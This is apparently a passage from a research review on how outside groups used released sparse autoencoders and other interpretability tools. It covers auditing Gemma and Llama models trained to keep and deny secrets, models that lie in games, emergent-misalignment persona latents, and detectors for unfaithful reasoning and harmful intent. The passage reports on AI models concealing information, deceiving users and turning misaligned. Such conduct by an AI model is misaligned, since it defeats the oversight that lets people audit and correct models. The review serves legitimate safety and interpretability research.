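Auditors would like to use a model's activations to find information that it doesn't reveal to its users. To test whether this is possible, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word but never writes it or confirms a correct guess. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to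 give.

The team ran a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents on the model's replies and translated the most active latents into words. It compared this method with the logit lens, which needs no extra training, and with several others that use only text. The table gives the share of models for which each method found the word on at least one of ten prompts.

| Method | Success with one guess per prompt | Success with five guesses per prompt |
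|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word | 0% | |
| Use prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | |
| Begin the model's reply with "My secret word is", before the game | 15% | |
| Do the same after three turns of the game | 70% | |
| Have another model guess from the hints | 95% | |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 35% | 55% |

The SAE did no better than the logit lens, and reading the hints worked best. The researchers reasonably point out that a model with a hidden goal wouldn't give hints, and that the logit lens is well suited to single-token secrets. Still, the experiment gave no evidence that the SAE was needed.

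In a second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made the test harder. They added a Gemma model that assumes the user is of a particular gender and denies doing so, and they trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow coded instructions without revealing them. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from a transcript, with or without help from a tool.

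An SAE can give the auditor hundreds of active latents, many of them active on almost everything. The team therefore ranked latents by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the latent's average strength at the selected tokens and $d_f$ is the fraction of ordinary text on which it is active. A latent with a strength of 2 that is active on 1% of text scores 9.2, while one with a strength of 5 that is active on half of all text scores only 3.5.

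Information from the SAEs and the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same kind of information from the model before it was trained on the secret mostly didn't help, so the tools were detecting something about the secret. But writing the start of the model's reply, or having the model write the user's next message, revealed the gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time. The SAEs did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations.

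In an earlier draft, the internal methods looked much better on the Taboo models. The researchers had trained those models only on the game, which biased their activations towards the secret word. The advantage disappeared when they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Anyone who tests an interpretability tool on a model with an implanted secret should probably check for the same problem.

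The Taboo models have become a common test for other methods, and the newer methods don't need SAEs. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups similar activations and looks for groups that appear only after fine-tuning. For 17 of 21 Taboo models, at least one such group had the secret word among its top four tokens. This isn't directly comparable with the SAE results, since the method can propose several groups and compares the fine-tuned model with the original. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two versions' output scores instead. For a model whose secret word was "smile", it found "selfies" and "photographers".

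Cywiński and colleagues chose their base models partly because public SAEs existed for them. Google's release of Gemma Scope therefore helped make Gemma 2 9B a standard subject for research on models that keep secrets, including work that doesn't use Google's SAEs.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start recommending that AI enslave humanity. OpenAI researchers had used SAEs to trace this in GPT-4o to latents for "personas", such as a toxic character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for persona latents in four open-weight models and asked where the personas came from.

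They used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 27B, and SAEs from two other researchers for a Llama and a Qwen model. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. For each latent $i$, they then compared its average activity in the two copies:

$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}}$$

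Comparing each misaligned copy with one trained on good advice, instead of with the original model, cancels out changes that come only from training on a lot of medical text. In the misaligned copies, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while latents for refusals and the assistant's identity became less active.

The team read the labels of the latents that had changed most, picked 126 promising ones, and amplified each in a model fine-tuned only on good advice. Of these, 25 caused misaligned answers. The most effective, in Gemma 3 27B, represents attempts to switch the assistant into an "evil" mode. Amplifying it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Amplifying a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty had the opposite effect in a misaligned Gemma 2 9B, cutting its rate of misaligned answers from 27.5%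 to 1.25%.

As a control, the team also amplified 50 latents chosen at random from the 200 most changed. In the three smaller models, the random latents caused misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5% for those picked by label. The labels clearly helped, even though most of the latents picked by label did nothing. The team doesn't report this comparison for the 27B model, which had the most dramatic result.

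To find out where the personas came from, the researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful latents. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of abuse and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these documents made the models incoherent but rarely misaligned, even after another model had cleaned up the text. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers, which GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same documents as inspiration, caused more misalignment. Gemma 3 27B then gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random documents. Both the content of the training data and its form therefore affected misalignment.

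This is the best outside study of the group for alignment. It has good controls and a surprising result about training data, and the SAEs contributed substantially to its findings. Other researchers have found directions for misaligned behaviour without SAEs, and Vetter and colleagues don't compare their steering with those. But an SAE provides many separate directions, which let the team show that misalignment takes several forms. In Gemma 2 9B, one latent produced demands for worship and another produced lectures on how men and women should behave. A single average direction would have combined these behaviours. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses SAE latents during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment.

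Chopra (2026), working alone, studied more ordinary training in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, maths, refusing harmful requests and using software tools, then examined the results with Gemma Scope 2. After training on logical inference, activations in layer 22 pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the similarity between the strengths of the SAE's latents was only 0.56. The SAE evidently magnifies changes that are hard to see in raw activations. However, Chopra doesn't report how similar the activations of two unrelated texts are, so it is hard to tell whether 0.96 means that little has changed.

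The claim most relevant to safety is that learning to refuse disrupts early layers more than late ones, unlike the other tasks. Chopra counts 30 disrupted latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. To get these counts, Chopra split the change in activations into separate directions, flagged the directions that switched unusually many latents on or off, and looked up ten latents for each flagged direction. The counts therefore represent only three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

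Even the three directions selected in layer 7 may result from the selection rule. One direction explained 89% of the change in that layer, and Chopra kept only enough directions to explain 90%, so there were probably only three to choose from. A direction had to be 1.5 standard deviations above the average to count as unusual, but with three numbers, none can be more than about 1.41 standard deviations above it. If no direction qualified, the rule selected the top five, which here would mean all three. A more direct measure gives the opposite result, that the later layer changed more. After safety training, the similarity of the latent strengths was 0.90 in layer 7 and 0.71 in layer 22.

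### Lies and faulty reasoning

Searching Neuronpedia for latents labelled "deception" may not turn up ones that are active when a model lies. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested this with Gemma Scope on transcripts of a game in which models lied to win. The latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies, as were two labelled for political falsehoods and misinformation in the news. Only one latent, labelled for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

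The result is a reason to be cautious about labels, which are usually based on the passages where a latent is most active. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label with no other support weak evidence of what the latent means. A latent that responds to stories about betrayal may not respond when the model itself is lying. Other latents might, and a better way to look for them would be to compare honest and dishonest transcripts, much as Vetter and colleagues compared good and bad training.

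*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used Anthropic's circuit-tracing library to build attribution graphs for 100 prompts that gave Qwen3-4B a secret key. The study followed connections in the graphs to latents for concealment and negation, and kept the 112 that could flip the model's answer between honest and deceptive in tests. But the prompts contained words related to deception, so some of these latents may respond to the words rather than to the model's intention to deceive.

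Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a graph's overall shape can show that a reasoning step is wrong. The team, at Meta, trained its own transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and used Anthropic's library to draw a graph for each step. It then trained a classifier to predict errors from measures of each graph, such as how many latents were active and how densely they were connected.

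The table gives the probability, as a percentage, that the method rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Task | Attribution graphs | Best other method tested | Logistic regression probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 54.2 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 62.6 | 55.9 |

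The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the other methods missed. But the classifier mostly learned the errors of one task. After training only on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 on the school problems, below the best simple method. None of the comparison methods checked the answer, either. A short program can check arithmetic perfectly, and the team used one to label the arithmetic steps. For the school problems, the labels came mainly from a larger Llama model that read the text. Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a way to study errors.

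In one example, the team used the graph to investigate and correct an arithmetic error. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied by 7 too early. In the graph, the team found an unusually active multiplication latent in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model added the remaining 7 first and got the right answer, 147. A program that checks arithmetic could have caught the mistake, but it wouldn't have identified the latent. The team fixed another error by amplifying a latent, but two successes don't show how often such repairs work.

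Reasoning can also be correct but unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reused Meta's transcoders to look for this. They drew graphs only for selected tokens in each sentence and trained a detector to compare the sequence of graphs with the model's ordinary activations for the same sentences. If the two had different structures, the detector flagged the reasoning as unfaithful.

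On four datasets, the detector was right 69 to 78% of the time, more often than any of the 11 other methods tested. Meta's method ran out of memory on two of the datasets. The strongest simple baseline on some measures was a language model that judged the written reasoning, and the detector's F1 scores were 1.4 to 10.5 points higher. That comparison favours the detector because it had been trained on labelled examples. Human annotators assigned the labels using visible signs of unfaithfulness, so a detector that found hidden unfaithfulness in convincing text would be marked wrong.

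Other researchers have used the library to explain particular behaviors of reasoning models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traced why a model outputs "Wait" and reconsiders its work. Latents that directly promote such words contributed most, and the graphs looked similar when the model seemed confused by a typo.

### How independent the researchers were

All of these studies involved researchers from outside the company that released the tool, but some of these outsiders had close ties to it. Cywiński and Ryd, for example, did both of their studies in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Their co-authors included people who had built Gemma Scope.

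| Study | Released tool | Ties to the tool's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma Scope | Two co-authors also co-wrote the Gemma Scope paper |
| Cywiński and colleagues, first study | Gemma Scope | Same two co-authors |
| Cywiński and colleagues, second study | Gemma Scope; an SAE for Llama | Three advisers co-wrote the Gemma Scope paper; two other co-authors work at Anthropic |
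| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, other SAEs | None apparent; University of Bonn, with public funding |
| Chopra | Gemma Scope 2 | None apparent; works alone |
| Zhao and colleagues | Anthropic's circuit-tracing library | None apparent at the time; Meta staff and an intern from the University of Edinburgh |
| Shen and colleagues | Meta's transcoders | None apparent; five universities |

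Despite the close ties, the two studies of secrets are among the least favourable to Google's SAEs, and the researchers themselves found that their first set of models had made the tools look more useful than they were. The ties matter more for judging what the release achieved, because people who had built Gemma Scope didn't need a public download to use it, and their advice may have been as important to the early studies as the weights.

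Vetter and colleagues provide better evidence of the release's value. They did careful work with public weights, public labels and a university computing cluster. Chopra's study shows how accessible this research has become, since one person could analyse three layers at three SAE widths without training any SAEs. It also shows that easy access doesn't replace the scrutiny a mentor or co-author might have given the selection rule.

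### Deployed models and larger models

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues found that only a small minority of SAE studies are mainly about safety or alignment. Even among the studies described here, those on hallucination and arithmetic are as much about reliability as alignment. The studies on secrets, deception and emergent misalignment are closer to the problems that alignment researchers worry about most.

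None of the studies reports that its findings changed how a company trains or tests a deployed model. Vetter and colleagues suggest removing some villainous material from training data, but they couldn't afford to train a model from scratch to test this. Companies may have used some of these ideas without announcing it. Outside auditors would have trouble using these ideas because, as Cywiński and colleagues note, auditors generally can't see the internals of models they test before release.

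In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They argue that testing behaviour alone can miss failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, but they consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to catch these failures. The studies of secrets and deception support that caution. The tools found traces of what the models were hiding, but text-only methods usually did better at uncovering the secrets, and obvious labels failed to identify lies.

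Most of the outside findings come from models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Two of these findings have counterparts in leading companies' models: the persona latents in GPT-4o and the latents for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These counterparts make it more likely that the open-model results apply to other models.

There is little evidence about how model size affects the other findings. The second study of secrets included a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it gave that model a different kind of secret from the Gemma models. In the work on emergent misalignment, steering was most effective in the largest of the four models, but the models also differ in design and in the SAEs available for them. Vetter and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for much larger models or for models without suitable SAEs. Nguyen and colleagues could extend their work on hallucination to models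 of up to 35 billion parameters without waiting for a tool to be released.

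## Outside tests of sparse autoencoders

Many studies that used SAEs to investigate models never checked whether a method needing less compute would have worked as well. In early 2025, several groups focused on that comparison. Open SAEs made it fairly easy, because anyone could run a released SAE and a competing method on the same model activations.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma Scope with simpler methods on two obvious uses for a latent, detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included each concept, and Gemma's ordinary answers served as counterexamples. The detection test also had harder counterexamples, which used a related word in a different sense.

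Most of the rival methods learned from 144 of these texts per concept. The simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it:

$$w = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

Researchers can use the resulting direction to detect the concept or add it to activations to steer the model. The SAE had no training examples, only the latent whose label had supplied the concept.

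The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($r$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. Steering that is strong enough to ruin the text therefore scores zero.

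| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | |

The SAEs' low detection score was due more to their labels than to their latents. When the team used the training examples to pick a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but this was only about the same as counting words. Picking latents this way didn't improve steering at all. Detection and steering evidently have different requirements, since the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAEs.

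Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor result to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that explanation by keeping Gemma Scope and replacing the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They then dropped latents with little direct effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

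With tags from several of the sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Some of the improvement came from choosing better latents, since the chosen ones beat random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. However, the comparison with LoRA favors the SAE, because keeping only the best matches leaves out every topic for which the SAE has no good latent, and the LoRA score comes from AxBench's harder set of concepts. The simpler topics raised prompting's score too, so they might well have raised LoRA's.

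SAEs have also performed worse at steering on other models. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two methods were applied to different layers, which may explain some of the gap.

### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that should favour SAEs. If a few latents match the concept being learned, a probe limited to those latents should need fewer examples and pick up fewer misleading patterns. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They compared SAE probes, which used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, with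 five kinds of ordinary probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats other methods on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, the team picked the best method for each dataset using validation data, then checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved scores on new data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

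SAE probes also tended to generalize less well to test data that differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC dropped to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They had used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its strength on the last token. When Kantamneni's team tried the Anthropic method on 60 of its datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. That figure fell to 8.7% after the team gave the ordinary probes a learned way to combine tokens. The accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes a pattern in which SAEs repeatedly looked promising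 until the researchers found a stronger baseline.

In another encouraging result, a latent for ungrammatical text was active on many sentences that CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, lists as correct. When three language models labelled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority label differed from CoLA's on 25% of them. On such mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on CoLA's labels, presumably because one latent has little capacity to fit the errors.

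The team repeated its core tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, an SAE suite from another group, and got similar results. It also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma 2 2B and found no significant improvement from the newer ones. Inexperience with the tools probably doesn't explain these results, since two co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope.

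### Google's own test and its change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of probes meant to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for harmful requests, some with jailbreaks attached, and for ordinary instructions. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The team then tested the probes on other datasets with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

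An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new ones. Probes on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage.

The chat SAEs in the first Gemma Scope had not been trained on conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost relevant information. An ordinary probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new ones.

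The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so no SAE could have done meaningfully better, and the task could only show whether SAEs did worse. The SAEs had also improved the ordinary probe. While looking through latents that separated the two classes, the team noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other accidental clues before the comparison.

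Because of this and other groups' findings, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues cite AxBench, the study of 113 datasets, and a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove knowledge from a model. They considered most of the successes niche or contrived and suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs. They planned instead to compare versions of a model and to study models trained to deceive and models that reason before answering.

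Sam Marks, who had worked on SAEs and auditing games, objected that the harmful-intent test had little to do with what SAEs are for. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield probes that generalise better, and thought a fairer test would let a person read the labels and discard latents that shouldn't matter. Marks had used this approach to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender, without any examples that separated profession from gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task.

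This objection is a good reason not to judge SAEs by one probing task. Smith and colleagues say they are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But the decision didn't depend on that task alone. In reply to Marks, a team member also cited failures on other tasks and known defects such as missing features and absorption.

Nine months later, the team released Gemma Scope 2. The team had stopped trying to improve SAEs but still thought people should use them. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling model behaviour, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* offers the new suite to the community as a tool. During the earlier project, the team had also identified three ways to make a better suite, and Gemma Scope 2 uses versions of all of them. The team had found that training existing SAEs a little further on chat data worked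 as well as starting again, and that a modified penalty could remove most of the overactive latents with little downside. It had also singled out Matryoshka SAEs as promising.

### What interpretability scores measure

Developers often cite an automatic interpretability score as evidence for their SAEs. As in OpenAI's work on GPT-2's neurons, a latent's label scores highly if a language model can use it to predict where the latent is active.

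In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) calculated such scores for models with random weights. They replaced the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained SAEs on the randomized models. In many settings, the scores were close to those for the trained models, especially with the larger ones. As a control, they gave a model fresh random noise in place of each word, and its score was close to chance.

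A random network can score well because it still passes along which word it received. An SAE can then learn a latent for a single word, and a label such as "the word *river*" predicts that latent's activity very well. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned, though this doesn't mean the latents from trained models are meaningless.

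More interpretable SAEs aren't reliably better for steering, either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on two Gemma models and a Qwen model, then ranked them by interpretability and by AxBench's steering score. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time, since (1 + 0.298) / 2 ≈ 0.65.

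Wang and colleagues also selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores were on average 53% higher than with the best earlier selection method, and they no longer correlated with interpretability. Someone who wants to steer a model should therefore test what a latent does before relying on a clear label.

The benchmarks researchers use to choose between SAE designs also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests in SAEBench, the standard collection. One of them, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the latents most important to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a probe for that category more than probes for others. Chanin ran it five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 latents switched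 off, the average score was 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.083, nearly as large as the average score, for a single run of each to show reliably which was better.

With 500 latents switched off, scores on this test and on spurious correlation removal also fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a finished one. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal could give worse SAEs higher scores. Chanin recommends using neither test. The most reliable test was a version of the 113-dataset probing test, where a score difference of 0.008 was enough to tell two SAEs apart when the probes used five latents. Variants of a single design were still hard to distinguish with this test.

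Because of this noise, some published improvements in SAE design may be illusory, and researchers may have missed some real ones. The audit doesn't undermine AxBench or the study of 113 datasets, since neither relied on the two failed tests.

### Where labels fail

Absorption is one reason a latent can stay inactive on text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such cases in a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. They gave GPT-4.1-mini passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of their new passages and 23 on at most a fifth.

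In a blind comparison with the original passages, people judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from those that had succeeded, compared with 83% for real activating passages. Flaws in the new passages therefore don't explain the failures. Only about 6% of the interpretable latents had this problem, but the researchers had to exclude 79% of the latents in million-latent SAEs, for reasons such as being active too rarely to test. The problem was worse in wider SAEs, including in seven designs from SAEBench, so it isn't limited to Google's suite.

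*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested Gemma Scope 2's labels on Neuronpedia across languages. Serbian is well suited to this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, added paraphrases, and ran them through Gemma 3 27B.

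Many latents follow meaning. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of the latents active on either one, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. But rewording changes which latents are active even within a language, since an English sentence and its English paraphrase shared only 63%.

Karne then picked latents that were active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and had labels describing a meaning. These latents missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in the same words in Latin script. The factor of four is an upper limit because Karne chose latents already active on the English and Russian versions, a bias that doesn't affect the comparison between scripts. The labels didn't indicate these misses, so an auditor who monitors a latent for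 violent content could overlook the same content in a less common language.

### Known and unknown concepts

The best general defence of SAEs is that most of the unfavourable tests used them for the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that these tests start from a concept someone has already named, such as harmful intent or the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher who can name a concept can collect examples of it and train a probe, or mention it in a prompt. An SAE is at a disadvantage against a probe because its reconstruction has less information than the original activation, and against prompting because chat models have been trained extensively to follow prompts.

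SAEs are more useful, they argue, when the researcher is trying to find the relevant concept. For example, a researcher studying what makes people click on headlines knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks. The researcher can't train a probe for every possible answer, but an SAE offers thousands of candidates to check against the data.

Google's discovery of the question marks fits this argument, as does the study of emergent misalignment that found separate latents for demanding worship and for lecturing about gender roles. But simpler methods can also lead to discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop, while human ones tended to end in a space. An ordinary probe could have revealed the same flaw, since it was most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens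 of other text. Uncovering what models had been trained to keep secret was also a discovery problem, and text-only methods mostly beat SAEs at it.

The defence explains the pattern of results well, but few studies have tested it against strong alternatives. According to one reply to Marks, it is unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

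### Which verdicts needed released weights

Some of the criticisms apply only to one release or its labels. AxBench's low detection score came largely from Neuronpedia's labels for the first Gemma Scope. About half of the gap in detecting harmful intent came from training that suite's chat SAEs on the wrong kind of text, which Google fixed in Gemma Scope 2. Karne links the misses in Serbian to the small amount of Serbian in models' training data, so they may be less of a problem for more common languages. The rest of the gap on harmful intent, the lack of any gain on the 113 datasets and the growing number of misses in wider SAEs look like problems with the method, at least as developers currently practise it. The problems with interpretability scores and benchmarks concern how researchers evaluate SAEs, whoever trained them.

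| Study | SAEs used | Could outsiders have done it without released SAEs? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma Scope | Yes, by training and labelling SAEs for four layers |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and others | Yes, with fewer and smaller SAEs |
| Heap and colleagues | Their own | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Their own | Yes |
| Tian and colleagues | Gemma Scope and SAEBench's | Only for the smaller SAEs |
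| Chanin | Gemma Scope and others; many of his own | Mostly |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma Scope | No, because they were reassessing that suite |
| Karne | Gemma Scope 2, with some checks on Llama Scope | No, because the suite's labels were the subject |

Heap and colleagues had to train their own SAEs because the big public suites don't cover networks with random weights. Wang and colleagues compared five SAE designs, only one of which, JumpReLU, is in Google's suites. Outsiders could therefore have learned, from published methods and open-weight models alone, that interpretability scores are a poor guide.

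The released weights saved money for AxBench and the study of 113 datasets, and also made their results harder to dismiss. If the researchers had trained their own SAEs and found that they lost to simple probes, critics could have blamed the training. Instead, they tested Gemma Scope, which Wu and colleagues considered the best set of SAEs available for Gemma models. Google cited the results when it changed its priorities. The influence was partly internal, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the study of 113 datasets and Google's own report.

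## Releasing tools compared with publishing only a paper

Outsiders could have reached many of the conclusions about SAEs by training their own. For any released tool, we can ask who would have rebuilt it from the paper alone, how soon, at what cost and how well. Some evidence comes from cases where developers published a method but withheld the trained weights. In 2024, Anthropic did this with SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI with SAEs for GPT-4, and Anthropic again with crosscoders that compare two models.

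### SAEs that outsiders trained themselves

Without activations from Claude or GPT-4, outsiders could apply the published methods only to open-weight models. In October 2024, four months after OpenAI's paper, a group based at Fudan University did so on a large scale. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with both types at every layer. The first Gemma Scope had transcoders at every layer only for its 2B model.

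| | Anthropic's SAEs | OpenAI's SAEs | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet (closed) | GPT-4 (closed) | Llama 3.1 8B (open) |
| Layers | The middle one | One, five-sixths of the way through | All 32 |
| Sites per layer | 1 | 1 | 4, counting transcoders |
| Latents in the widest | 34 million | 16 million | 128,000 |

The group took the TopK rule from OpenAI and a way of weighting latents from Anthropic, then made its own improvements. For example, it trained its SAEs with 50 active latents per token, then replaced the TopK rule with a threshold that lets through 50 on average, so the number can vary between tokens. The SAEs reconstructed activations almost exactly as well after the change.

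Another change by He and colleagues was to drop the part of OpenAI's method that resets every latent's direction to length 1 after each training step. When they restored it for comparison, the SAE explained at least 5 percentage points less of the variance. They suspected a bug in their copy of OpenAI's method and left the question for later. Readers therefore can't tell whether the change was an improvement, even though OpenAI had published its code as well as a paper.

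The group did not need storage on the scale of Google's 20 pebibytes because it generated activations during training instead of saving them. A token of text takes 2 bytes, while its activation in Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8,000. The software fills a buffer in memory, trains on activations drawn from it at random, and refills it when half have been used. A single Nvidia A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE this way, but the model has to process the same text again for each new SAE.

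In January 2025, the company Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models, one of them with 70 billion parameters, far larger than any model in Google's suites. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* identifies the starting point as a method that Anthropic had published in April 2024. The release covered only one layer of each model, and Goodfire already had a commercial reason to train the SAEs because they powered its paid API. The non-profit EleutherAI has also trained SAEs for Llama models.

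These efforts suggest that outsiders would have replaced part of the first Gemma Scope within several months. The evidence is imperfect, because Llama Scope and Goodfire's SAEs both came out after Gemma Scope, and Llama Scope drew on the Gemma Scope paper for some of its choices. The replacement would also have been smaller. Llama Scope has two widths and one sparsity level, while Google released several sparsity levels for each SAE and some SAEs with a million latents. None of these outside efforts is close in scale to Gemma Scope 2, which has SAEs for every layer of ten models.

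### Crosscoders

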